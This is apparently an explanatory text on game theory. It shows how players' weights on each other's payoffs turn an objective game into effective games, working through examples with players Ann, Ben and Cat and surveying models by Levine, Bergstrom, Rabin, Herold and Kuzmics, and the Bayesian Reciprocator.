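If the objective game has no greed or no fear, one of the thresholds is negative, so every weight from 0 to 1 is above it and some of the types cannot occur.

| Objective game | Example (R, S, T, P) | δ_C | δ_D | Possible types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, R + P > T + S | 4.5, 0, 5, 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | unconditional defector, conditional cooperator, unconditional cooperator |
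| Prisoner's Dilemma, R + P < T + S | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | unconditional defector, conditional defector, unconditional cooperator |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, R + P = T + S | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | unconditional defector, unconditional cooperator |
| Snowdrift | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | conditional defector, unconditional cooperator |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 1, 3, 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | conditional cooperator, unconditional cooperator |
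| Cooperation dominant | 4, 2, 3, 1 | −1 | −1 | unconditional cooperator |

The names of the types describe what players do, not their motives. Completely selfish players are conditional cooperators in the Stag Hunt and conditional defectors in the Snowdrift game. Salahshour and Couzin call conditional defectors "anti-social" because they cooperate with the selfish and defect against altruists. That label seems harsh for a selfish driver in the Snowdrift game, who shovels when the other driver will not and stays in the car when the other is already digging.

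Classifying players requires comparing the thresholds with the full range of possible weights, 0 to 1, as well as checking their signs. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, study a game called Leader, with T > S > R > P. Two pedestrians reach a turnstile, and each does best by going first while the other waits. Waiting while the other goes first is second best, and both are worse off if they both wait or both walk. With T = 4, S = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, δ_C = 2 and δ_D = −2. The signs alone would group Leader with Snowdrift, but no weight from 0 to 1 reaches 2, so every player is a conditional defector. Even an altruistic pedestrian wants one of them to go first. A game can have unconditional cooperators only if δ_C < 1, which means R > S.

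The derivation also divides by T − S, so it works only if T is greater than S. In Merrick and Shafi's version of the Battle of the Sexes, S > T > R > P. With S = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, every player is a conditional defector, but the formulas give δ_C = −1 and δ_D = 3, which would make every player a conditional cooperator. The result is wrong because dividing by a negative number reverses both inequalities. Writing out the player's four subjective payoffs and comparing them directly is safer in such games.

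### The same table from biology

Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, use the same transformed payoffs for relatives. For players with average relatedness r, the payoffs are R, (S + rT)/(1 + r), (T + rS)/(1 + r) and P, which are Salahshour and Couzin's formulas with δ = r/(1 + r). Full siblings, with r = 1/2, therefore have a weight δ of 1/3, and clones, with r = 1, have the maximum of 1/2.

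In the Donation Game, the condition δ > c/(b + c) becomes rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, the standard condition in biology for when natural selection favors helping a relative. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* describes the same change from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a game where cooperation is dominant, which it calls the Harmony Game.

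Ito and Tanimoto find that relatedness can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into any of the other three games, and can turn a Snowdrift or a Stag Hunt into the game where cooperation is dominant. No other changes occur, because a positive weight on the other player's payoff only reduces greed and fear. It can remove either but cannot create one that was absent, so it cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Snowdrift.

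The two models share this arithmetic. Relatedness changes which strategy selection favours, because a gene for helping can spread through the relatives who receive the help, whereas the weight in Salahshour and Couzin's model changes only what a player wants to do.

### Ann, Ben and Cat

Ann and Ben now get new weights, and a third player, Cat, joins them. All three face the game with R = 4.5.

| Player | δ | R | S | T | P | Game the player sees | Type |
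|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unconditional defector |
| Ben | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 1 | Stag Hunt | Conditional cooperator |
| Cat | 0.30 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant | Unconditional cooperator |

Ann values a dollar for the other player at about 5 cents of her own, Ben at about 18 cents of his and Cat at about 43 cents of hers. These modest differences put them in three different games because greed and fear are small here compared with T − S.

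To build the game between Ann and Ben, we replace the objective payoffs in each cell with the value each player places on that outcome, listing Ann's first. If Ann cooperates and Ben defects, she gets 0 and he gets 5. She values this at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and he values it at 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 0 = 4.25. The other cells work the same way.

| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: C** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.25, 4.25 |
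| **Ann: D** | 4.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Next, Ben plays someone who also has a weight of 0.15.

| | Second Ben: C | Second Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben: C** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.75, 4.25 |
| **Ben: D** | 4.25, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Finally, he plays Cat.

| | Cat: C | Cat: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben: C** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.75, 3.5 |
| **Ben: D** | 4.25, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

### What changes with the opponent

Ben's payoffs are the same in all three tables. He values mutual cooperation at 4.5, defecting against a cooperator at 4.25, mutual defection at 1 and cooperating with a defector at 0.75. Only his opponent's payoffs change from table to table, because they depend on that opponent's own weight.

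Ben likes Ann and Cat equally, giving each a weight of 0.15. He would cooperate with Ann if he knew she was going to cooperate, and he would defect against Cat if he knew she was going to defect.

Ann gains by defecting whatever Ben does, so if he knows her weight, he expects her to defect and defects too. Cat gains by cooperating whatever Ben does, so he cooperates with her. Against a player with the same weight as his own, Ben's best choice depends on what each expects of the other, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If Ben can tell his opponents apart, his behaviour therefore varies with his opponent even though his valuation stays the same.

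When Ben is unsure what the other player will do, his weight determines how confident he has to be before he cooperates. Cooperating gains him 0.25 if the other cooperates and costs him 0.25 if the other defects, so he should cooperate if he thinks the chance of cooperation is above one half. For any conditional cooperator, the required chance is

(δ_D − δ)/(δ_D − δ_C)

It is 80 per cent at a weight of 0.12 and 20 per cent at 0.18. Two conditional cooperators with the same beliefs about a stranger can therefore choose differently, which the four types alone would not show.

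Salahshour and Couzin say that conditional cooperators "punish selfishness by defection". This fairly describes the effect on Ann, who gets 1 from Ben when she could have had 5 from a cooperator, but it goes too far as a description of Ben's motive. His valuation contains no wish to hurt selfish people. He defects because he values mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at 0.75, and he would do the same to a kind player who he knew was about to defect by accident. Someone who wanted Ann to do badly because she is selfish would need a different valuation, with a weight that depends on the opponent.

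### When the effective game is symmetric

Of the three games, only the one between the two Bens is symmetric. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) defines a game as symmetric if both players have the same strategies and the row player's payoff matrix, A, is the transpose of the column player's, B, meaning that the rows of one are the columns of the other.

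For two players with weights δ₁ and δ₂, the entries for mutual cooperation and mutual defection always match, since everyone values those outcomes at R and P. The other entries match only if both players have the same subjective T and the same subjective S. Their subjective payoffs for exploiting a cooperator differ by (δ₂ − δ₁)(T − S). Since T and S are different, this is zero only if δ₁ = δ₂. All the entries therefore match if and only if the players have equal weights. Ann's subjective payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4.75 and Ben's is 4.25, a difference of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

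Some games look asymmetric only because of how the analyst labels the strategies. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a film. The game fails the test if the strategies are "opera" and "film", but *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) shows that it becomes symmetric if they are "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". No relabelling makes Ann and Ben's game symmetric. Swapping the names of Ben's strategies puts mutual cooperation and mutual defection in opposite corners of the table, and the game would then be symmetric only if R equalled P.

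When players perceive a symmetric game in their own ways, the perceived game is "often" asymmetric, as Salahshour and Couzin put it. Salahshour's stronger claim, that it is "in principle always asymmetric", is nearly true of strangers whose weights can be any number between 0 and 1, because an exact match would be a coincidence. It is less true of relatives. In his model with Couzin, offspring usually inherit their parent's exact weight, so many pairs in the population play a symmetric effective game.

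The effect of the asymmetry depends on whether a threshold lies between the two players' weights. Players with weights of 0.12 and 0.18 have different payoff tables, but both see a Stag Hunt and have the same best replies. If the weights are 0.09 and 0.11, one player always defects and the other is a conditional cooperator, even though the weights are closer together. Errors in estimating a weight therefore matter most near a threshold.

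### Why an average player will not do

One way to simplify a population with many different pairs is to treat every player as having the average weight. Averaging has a precedent in games where the objective payoffs differ. McAvoy and Hauert give each pair of players in the Donation Game a separate table, in which player *i* incurs a cost c*ᵢ* to provide a benefit b*ᵢ* to the other player, and both amounts can differ from player to player. These tables resemble effective games, but the asymmetry is already in the objective game, because an outsider could record the costs and benefits. In one version, each player's costs and benefits depend on her location in a large network. McAvoy and Hauert show that if payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread, this population evolves approximately as if everyone had the average cost and the average benefit.

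Averaging the weights of Ann, Ben and Cat gives 1/6. A player with this weight sees a Stag Hunt, with subjective payoffs of about 4.17 for exploiting a cooperator and 0.83 for cooperating with a defector. Three such players might all cooperate or all defect. The real group can do neither, because Ann defects against everyone and Cat cooperates with everyone. Averaging works for McAvoy and Hauert because their players inherit or copy strategies with probabilities that change smoothly with payoffs. A player who picks her best reply switches abruptly, and only when her weight crosses a threshold.

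### The general form

*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) gives the same construction for any number of players. Each player has a row of numbers, one for every player's objective payoff. Her subjective payoff is the sum of these objective payoffs, each multiplied by its number in her row. The rows for Ann and Ben are as follows:

| | Ann's objective payoff | Ben's objective payoff |
|---|---|---|
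| **Ann's row** | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Ben's row** | 0.15 | 0.85 |

If each row had a 1 for the player's own payoff and a 0 for the other's, the effective game would be the objective game.

Multiplying a whole row by a positive number never changes a player's choices, so De Luca keeps only the row's direction, which for two players is an angle on a circle. A player who cares only about themselves is at 0 degrees, and one who cares only about the other player is at 90. Ann is at about 3 degrees, Ben at 10 and Cat at 23. Weights from 0 to 1 cover a quarter of the circle, and the rest represents players who want to harm the opponent, themselves or both.

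De Luca uses the full range of attitudes to find which ones support each outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma. On average, mutual cooperation is supported by pairs who favour each other, mutual defection by pairs who are hostile to each other, and exploitation by pairs in which one player favours the other and gets hostility in return. These averages cover every possible pair of attitudes, including many that are probably rare among people. Ann and Ben defect against each other without hostility, since each puts a positive weight on the other's payoff.

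Merrick and Shafi's own model does not fit this form, because its players see different games in one payoff table according to how strongly each is drawn to large, moderate or small payoffs of her own. A player who likes moderate payoffs best might prefer 4.5 to 5 and so not want to exploit a cooperator, even if she does not care what the cooperator gets. Her payoffs for mutual cooperation or mutual defection could also differ from those in the objective game, whereas a fixed weight leaves both unchanged.

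With three players, De Luca's table has three rows and three columns, and Ben's row has separate entries for Ann and Cat. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, he gives both of them the same weight, but the algebra also works with different weights.

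## Valuations that change with the opponent

So far Ben has had one payoff table for everyone he meets, and only his opponents' tables have differed. But people are kinder to some opponents than to others, and if Ben is too, his own table changes with the opponent. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, call a player *discriminating* if she treats different types of opponent differently in the same situation. To build the effective games of such a player, an analyst needs a rule that sets the player's weight for each opponent. The main rules in the literature differ even on whether a player should care more or less about a generous opponent.

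### A weight that depends on the opponent's character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player a coefficient a between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists, zero for selfish players and negative for spiteful ones. Player i, facing player j, maximises

own payoff + w × opponent's payoff, where w = (a*ᵢ* + λa*ⱼ*)/(1 + λ)

The number λ, from 0 to 1, is the same for everyone and determines how much the opponent's character counts. At λ = 0 it does not count, and the weight w is fixed. Otherwise w lies between the two players' coefficients, and at λ = 1 it is halfway between them.

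A player's own payoff has a weight of 1 here, as in Hashidate's formula, so w corresponds to δ/(1 − δ). In the game with T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 for δ therefore become thresholds for w of (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/9 for cooperating with a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 for cooperating with a defector.

Suppose that λ = 0.5 and that Ann, Ben and Cat have coefficients of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Each row below shows one player's weight on each opponent (or on someone with the same coefficient) and the game the player sees.

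| | Facing Ann (−0.4) | Facing Ben (0.2) | Facing Cat (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | −0.4, Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.2, Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.1, Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Ben** | 0, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.2, Stag Hunt | 0.3, cooperation dominant |
| **Cat** | 0.2, Stag Hunt | 0.4, cooperation dominant | 0.5, cooperation dominant |

Ben now sees three different games. With a fixed weight of 0.2, he would have been a conditional cooperator towards everyone. Cat cooperates with Ben whatever he does, but she defects against Ann if she knows Ann's coefficient, because Ann is certain to defect and Cat does not like her enough to cooperate anyway.

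Levine's rule also brings the two players' weights closer together. The weights differ by (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which at λ = 0.5 is a third of the difference between the coefficients. At λ = 1 any two players put the same weight on each other, so a symmetric objective game always gives a symmetric effective game.

Under this rule, a player's valuations depend on what the opponent is like rather than on what she does. Suppose Ann moves first, Ben sees her choice, and both know each other's coefficients. If λ were 0, Ben would return Ann's cooperation, because he would value mutual cooperation at 5.4 and exploiting her at 5. Ann would therefore cooperate even though she is spiteful, since she would value mutual cooperation at 2.7 and mutual defection at 0.6. With λ = 0.5, Ben's dislike of spiteful people makes him indifferent to Ann's payoff, so he would exploit her if she cooperated.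 She therefore defects, and they get 1 each instead of 4.5.

In Levine's own model the coefficients are private, so Ben would have to judge Ann by her behaviour. If she cooperated, his opinion of her might improve.

### Why Levine needed λ

Fixed weights could not explain the behaviour of both proposers and responders in the ultimatum game. Levine used data from the last of ten rounds in experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, and scaled the sum at stake to $10. About 28 per cent of proposers demanded roughly $5 for themselves, 52 per cent roughly $6 and 20 per cent roughly $7. Responders accepted all of the $5 demands, about 80 per cent of the $6 demands and 65 per cent of the $7 demands. Levine treated the three groups of proposers as three types, and assumed that responders came from the same population.

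For 65 per cent of responders to accept a $7 demand, some of the middle group must accept it and others refuse, so people in that group must be indifferent between refusing and taking $3 while the proposer gets $7. If they put a fixed weight w on the other player's money, then w = −3/7. A proposer that spiteful would value a $6 demand at 0.80 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43 and a $7 demand at 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71, so the middle group should have demanded $7, but it demanded $6.

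Reciprocity removes the contradiction, because a large demand shows that the proposer is spiteful and makes responders less generous. Levine chose λ = 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful group, −0.22 for the middle group and 0.29 for the altruists. A responder in the middle group then puts a weight of −0.22 on a proposer from the same group, which is mild enough to accept a $6 demand, and −0.43 on a spiteful proposer, which is almost exactly −3/7.

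Levine then applied these numbers to the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or passing it to the other. He used the last move to estimate the altruists' coefficient, then examined the earlier moves without adjusting any other parameters. Players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game if they had the preferences in his model, compared with about 14.5 cents if they were selfish.

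In the population that fits these data, some 72 per cent of people have negative coefficients, and the formula implies that someone in the middle group would pay about 22 cents to make a random stranger lose a dollar. That seems high for people outside a bargaining experiment, so the case for λ > 0 is stronger than the case for these particular coefficients. Levine found that values of λ between roughly 0.35 and 0.49 could fit the ultimatum data.

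### Caring about the other's happiness

Levine's players care about the opponent's money. But someone who is glad when a friend is happy should care about the friend's subjective payoff, as Jamison (2011) argues in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*. Edgeworth avoided the circularity this creates, but the two utilities can be worked out together. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when a system of interdependent utilities gives a single answer for any number of people. With two players it consists of two equations, where π is a player's objective payoff and u the subjective one:

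u*ᵢ* = (1 − δ*ᵢ*)π*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*

u*ⱼ* = (1 − δ*ⱼ*)π*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼ*u*ᵢ*

Putting the second into the first gives

u*ᵢ* = (1 − δ*ᵢ*)π*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*(1 − δ*ⱼ*)π*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ*u*ᵢ*

and collecting the terms in u*ᵢ* gives

u*ᵢ* = [(1 − δ*ᵢ*)π*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*(1 − δ*ⱼ*)π*ⱼ*] / (1 − δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ*)

The shares of the two objective payoffs add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the familiar kind. The effective weight on the opponent's objective payoff is

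δ*ᵢ*(1 − δ*ⱼ*)/(1 − δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ*)

The denominator comes from feedback between the two players. If something pleases Ben, it pleases Cat because Ben is pleased, which pleases Ben a little more, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the effect by δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ*, so the total is 1/(1 − δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ*) times the original effect.

The effective weight falls as δ*ⱼ* rises, so a given player puts less weight on the payoff of a more altruistic opponent. The next table shows this for a player with δ*ᵢ* = 0.25 in the game with R = 4.5, where the thresholds for the effective weight are 0.1 and 0.2.

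| Opponent's δ*ⱼ* | Player's effective weight | Game the player sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Cooperation dominant |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The player cooperates with a selfish opponent, who exploits the player, but exploits the most altruistic opponent. An opponent with δ*ⱼ* = 0.75 gets most of her happiness from the player's, so she has a subjective payoff of 3.46 even when the player exploits her and she receives nothing. The player therefore values exploiting her at 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3.46 = 4.62, slightly more than the 4.5 from mutual cooperation.

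Jamison found the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 0, P = −6 and S = −9, and called it surprising. In that game a player needs a δ above 0.25 to cooperate with a selfish opponent, but above 0.4 to cooperate with someone whose own δ is 0.5.

Levine's rule gives the opposite answer, and the result is less robust than it looks. In a weighted average, someone who cares more about others cares less about her own money, so giving her money does less for her happiness. If everyone's own payoff has a weight of 1 instead, the first equation becomes u*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* + b*ᵢ*u*ⱼ*, and the solution is

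u*ᵢ* = (π*ᵢ* + b*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*)/(1 − b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ*)

The opponent's benevolence b*ⱼ* now appears only in the denominator, so it scales all of the player's subjective payoffs equally and cannot change her best replies. Kawabe and Kobayashi, in *Different Types of Misperception Regarding Benevolence*, illustrate this with a good-natured man (b = 1/2) who deals with a swindler. If he wrongly believes that the swindler is as benevolent as he is, his four subjective payoffs rise by about a third, from 3.02, 5.53, 4.02 and 2.51 to 4.00, 7.33, 5.33 and 3.33, and his best replies stay the same. The mistake can still ruin him, because it changes what he expects the swindler to do.

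The two ways of scaling a weight are interchangeable when players care about objective payoffs, but not when they care about each other's utility. Doubling all of Cat's subjective payoffs doesn't change what she chooses, but it doubles the influence of her happiness on Ben. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object to the whole approach because its predictions depend on a scale of utility that nobody can observe. They instead represent an altruist by a function that takes the other person's ranking of outcomes and returns the altruist's own ranking. This method needs no scale, but so far it covers only cases where one person decides and the other is affected, so it cannot yet supply both tables of an effective game.

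The claim that generous people invite exploitation therefore depends on the assumption that they care less than others about their own money. That may be true of some of them, but an analyst should have evidence for it before using the weighted average this way.

### Definitions that go round in circles

Weights between 0 and 1 determine a unique pair of utilities unless both weights are exactly 1. Each equation then reduces to u*ᵢ* = u*ⱼ*, which holds whenever the two utilities are equal, whatever their value. Other formulas fail more easily, and Ray and Vohra (2020) collect several examples in *Games of Love and Hate*. If each player's utility is 1 plus the other's, no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If each player's utility is the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, and the formula doesn't determine which.

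The third example has exactly one solution, but it makes no sense. Each player enjoys some good x and cares twice as much about the other's utility as about her own share of the good, so u*ᵢ* = x*ᵢ* + 2u*ⱼ*. The solution is u*ᵢ* = −(x*ᵢ* + 2x*ⱼ*)/3, so more of the good makes both players worse off. The problem is that any change in one player's utility causes a change twice as large in the other's. If player 1 loses a unit, her utility falls by 1, the other's falls by 2, hers then falls by another 4, and the process never settles.

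Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it rules out such explosions and has a single solution. They prove that if a system and all its parts are coherent and continuous, every Nash equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The theorem covers only games in which other people's actions affect a player solely through those people's own payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection takes money directly from the opponent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee Ann and Ben a Pareto optimal outcome just because they care about each other's happiness. In the game with R = 4.5, for example, two players who each put a δ of 0.2 on the other's utility have an effective weight of 1/6. They face a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

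Herold and Kuzmics give an example of a definition that contradicts itself. A spiteful player gets a utility of +1 if the other's utility is negative and −1 if it is not. An altruist gets +1 if the spiteful player's utility is positive and, to complete the example, −1 otherwise. If the spiteful player is happy, the altruist is happy too, which makes the spiteful player unhappy. But if he is unhappy, so is the altruist, which makes him happy. The contradiction arises because the utilities jump from one value to another, with no values in between that could satisfy both definitions. Spite itself does not cause it, since a spiteful player and an altruist with moderate linear weights have a solution.

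Herold and Kuzmics avoid the problem by naming the types first and writing down their utilities afterwards. Their *preference space* consists of a set of types, Θ, and a function

u(θ₁, θ₂, a₁, a₂)

which gives the subjective payoff of a player of type θ₁ who plays a₁ against an opponent of type θ₂ who plays a₂. A type is only a label, and the opponent's utility never enters the function. Nothing is left to solve, so nothing can go round in a circle. They took the idea from a 2007 model by Kalai and colleagues, in which players choose commitment devices that can respond to the opponent's device.

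All the valuations above fit this form. With a fixed weight, the function does not depend on θ₂. In Levine's model, the types are the coefficients, and the function is own payoff plus w times the opponent's payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Caring about utilities also fits, because solving the equations gives a function of only the two weights and the two objective payoffs. Herold and Kuzmics use the definition to show that when players can see each other's types, usually only discriminating preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

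A definition this general explains nothing by itself. If each player has two strategies, three types require 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 subjective payoffs, and an analyst who could choose them freely would face Binmore's complaint that enough parameters can fit anything. Levine's rule produces all 36 from three coefficients and λ. In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) extend the general approach by constructing a canonical space of types and giving a condition for a collection of types to fit into it. They also use it to separate true generosity from merely strategic generosity.

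### Responding to intentions

A player may also judge an opponent by what the opponent seems to be trying to do. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, shows that no payoff table can represent this, even one made for a particular pair of players. He uses a Battle of the Sexes in which the man prefers the opera and the woman prefers boxing. Suppose the man expects her to choose boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, her choice is friendly and he goes to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, she is making her own evening worse to spoil his, and he may go to the opera out of resentment. His strict preference reverses although her action is the same, and a payoff table can record only one of the two preferences. Rabin therefore lets payoffs depend on beliefs. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, set out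 his formula, in which a player maximises own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness), where kindness runs from −1 to 1/2. In the game with R = 4.5, cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting −1/2. A player who expects mutual cooperation gets 5.25 whether she cooperates or defects. If all the material payoffs were halved she would cooperate, and if they were doubled she would defect, which fits Rabin's premise that fairness matters less as the material sacrifice it requires grows.

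Levine preferred to let players care about whether their opponents are "nice people", because ordinary game theory can handle that. This approach leaves open how a player finds out whether an opponent is nice.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combine a weight that depends on the opponent's type with a way of learning that type. Their *Bayesian Reciprocator* maximises

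U*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* + Σ π*ⱼ* × B*ᵢⱼ*

where the sum runs over all the other players, and B*ᵢⱼ* is the probability player i gives to player j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. The weight on another player is therefore simply a belief. It approaches 1 for someone who is clearly of the same type and 0 for anyone else. In the game with R = 4.5, a Reciprocator sees a Prisoner's Dilemma when this belief is below 1/9, a Stag Hunt when it is between 1/9 and 1/4, and a game where cooperation is dominant when it is higher.

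A Reciprocator is defined as someone who values other Reciprocators, so the definition refers to itself. It avoids circularity much as a preference space does, because the beliefs are about which of several named types a player has. The other types in the main simulations are Selfish, which puts a weight of 0 on everyone, and Altruistic, which puts a weight of 1 on everyone.

Each Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that a new partner is of the same type and divides the rest equally among the other types. After seeing an action, the player updates by Bayes' rule:

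new belief in a type ∝ probability that this type would act that way × old belief

Players occasionally act by mistake, with probability ε. A player takes the action their type would choose with probability 1 − ε, and each of the other actions with probability ε divided by the number of available actions.

In the paper's example, a donor either keeps everything or pays 1 to give the other player 3. A Reciprocator gives if the belief exceeds 1/3. The following figures apply the rule to Bob's beliefs about Alice, with ε = 0.025.

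| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice keeps | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Alice gives | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Alice's refusal counts against her in the second row but in her favour in the fourth, because a Reciprocator would also refuse if Bob had just refused and so seemed selfish. If Bob refused by accident, he still believes that Alice is probably a Reciprocator, so he gives at his next turn. His gift raises her belief about him from 0.02 to 0.50, and she starts giving again. This updating lets Alice forgive Bob without a separate rule for forgiveness.

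The result in the last row is less attractive. Alice's generosity towards someone who has given her nothing shows that she is an altruist, and Bob's weight on her falls to 0.02, so he will take her gifts and give nothing back. Levine's players, by contrast, like altruists best.

To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that players who watched the same events know that they all watched them. Bob can then assume that Alice believes what an outsider would believe after seeing only what both of them saw.

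### How Reciprocators fare in simulations

Because a Reciprocator judges actions by their payoffs, the same rule works in new games. To test this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote a "Game Generator" that never produces the same decision twice. In the evolutionary runs, each decision involves two or three people, one of whom chooses. The program draws a random number of options, two on average, each with a random cost c (average 1) and benefit b (average 5). For each option, the chooser can either give up c so that one of the others receives c + b, or do nothing. No option has a label such as "cooperate", so fixed strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, cannot be applied.

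Ten players interact, and then one copies another's type, choosing players with higher objective payoffs more often. Very occasionally, the player switches to a random type instead. Repeating this many times shows how common each type is in the long run. With private interactions and an error rate of 2.5 per cent, Selfish was the most common type when each pair made fewer than three decisions together, and Reciprocator was the most common when they made three or more. With nine decisions per pair, Reciprocators beat Selfish players at any error rate below 30 per cent. They also outcompeted a type that tries to keep its total payoff level with its partner's.

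In another set of runs, no pair met twice, but players could watch others' decisions. Selfish players did best when few decisions were public. As more became public, the Reciprocators took over while following the same rule as before. They could withstand action errors of more than 20 per cent. Watching also helped the Reciprocators recognise altruists, who gave even to people known to be selfish.

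Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the Reciprocator with established strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in populations of 100. These included tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, strategies designed to extort cooperation, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that did not. The cooperative strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10 per cent, but the Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. It was the most common type for nearly all the combinations of error rate, game length and benefit tested, though permanent defectors still won when games were short and cooperation brought little benefit. Reciprocators were cooperating and not just surviving, since average payoffs were higher wherever they were common.

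### What the Reciprocator takes for granted

Reciprocators succeed partly because their initial beliefs cover exactly the types in the simulation, so they never meet a type they haven't considered. The initial 0.5 is also fixed, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that other values gave similar results. They suggest that players could learn these starting beliefs or discover new types, but they have not yet built this into the model.

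The assumption that everyone saw the same events is more fragile. When players sometimes misperceive an action, two Reciprocators can form different opinions of the same person while each believes that they agree. One may then punish someone the other thinks innocent, and look selfish for doing so. When every decision was public, Selfish players won once the rate of these misperceptions reached 7.5 per cent, far below the rate of action errors that Reciprocators could tolerate. Tracking who saw what can also require a lot of computation. If all decisions are private or all are public, the number of groups to track grows in proportion to the number of players, but in mixed cases N players may require up to 2ᴺ groups, which is 1,024 for ten players and over a million for twenty.

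Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the behaviour of a Reciprocator without becoming one. This is true of the Selfish players they simulate, who take the best payoff in each decision and never think ahead. A selfish player who did think ahead could give for several rounds, raise others' belief that it is a Reciprocator close to 1, and stop giving shortly before the end. Levine's model allows for such players, because everyone in it considers how their actions affect their reputations. The simulations don't test how well Reciprocators would do against selfish players who think ahead.

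## Solving the game when players know each other's valuations

If Ann, Ben and Cat know one another's weights, an analyst can solve each of their effective games in three steps. The analyst first finds each player's best reply to each of the opponent's strategies, comparing only that player's own subjective payoffs. The analyst then finds the pure equilibria, which are the cells where both players are making a best reply, and finally looks up what the players receive in those cells of the objective game.

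Here is Ann and Ben's game again, with T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0. Ann's weight is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.15. Best replies are in bold.

| | Ben: C | Ben: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: C** | 4.5, **4.5** | 0.25, 4.25 |
| **Ann: D** | **4.75**, 0.75 | **1**, **1** |

Ann's best replies are both in the bottom row, and Ben's are on the diagonal. Only mutual defection has two bold numbers, so it is the only pure equilibrium. Each player gets an objective payoff of 1 there.

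The third step is easy to forget because mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoffs in both tables. It matters when Ann meets Cat, whose weight is 0.3. Ann defects and Cat cooperates, so Ann gets 5 and Cat gets 0, but their subjective payoffs are 4.75 and 1.5. An analyst who stopped at the subjective payoffs would wrongly conclude that Cat does better against Ann than Ben does.

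### The payoffs of Ann, Ben and Cat

The table below gives the objective payoff of the player named in each row. A player can also meet someone with the same weight as hers.

| | Against Ann | Against Ben | Against Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 2.625 | 4.5 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Ann and Cat each have a dominant strategy, so they would play the same way if they knew nothing about their opponents. Only Ben uses the information, which lets him avoid being exploited by Ann without losing Cat's cooperation.

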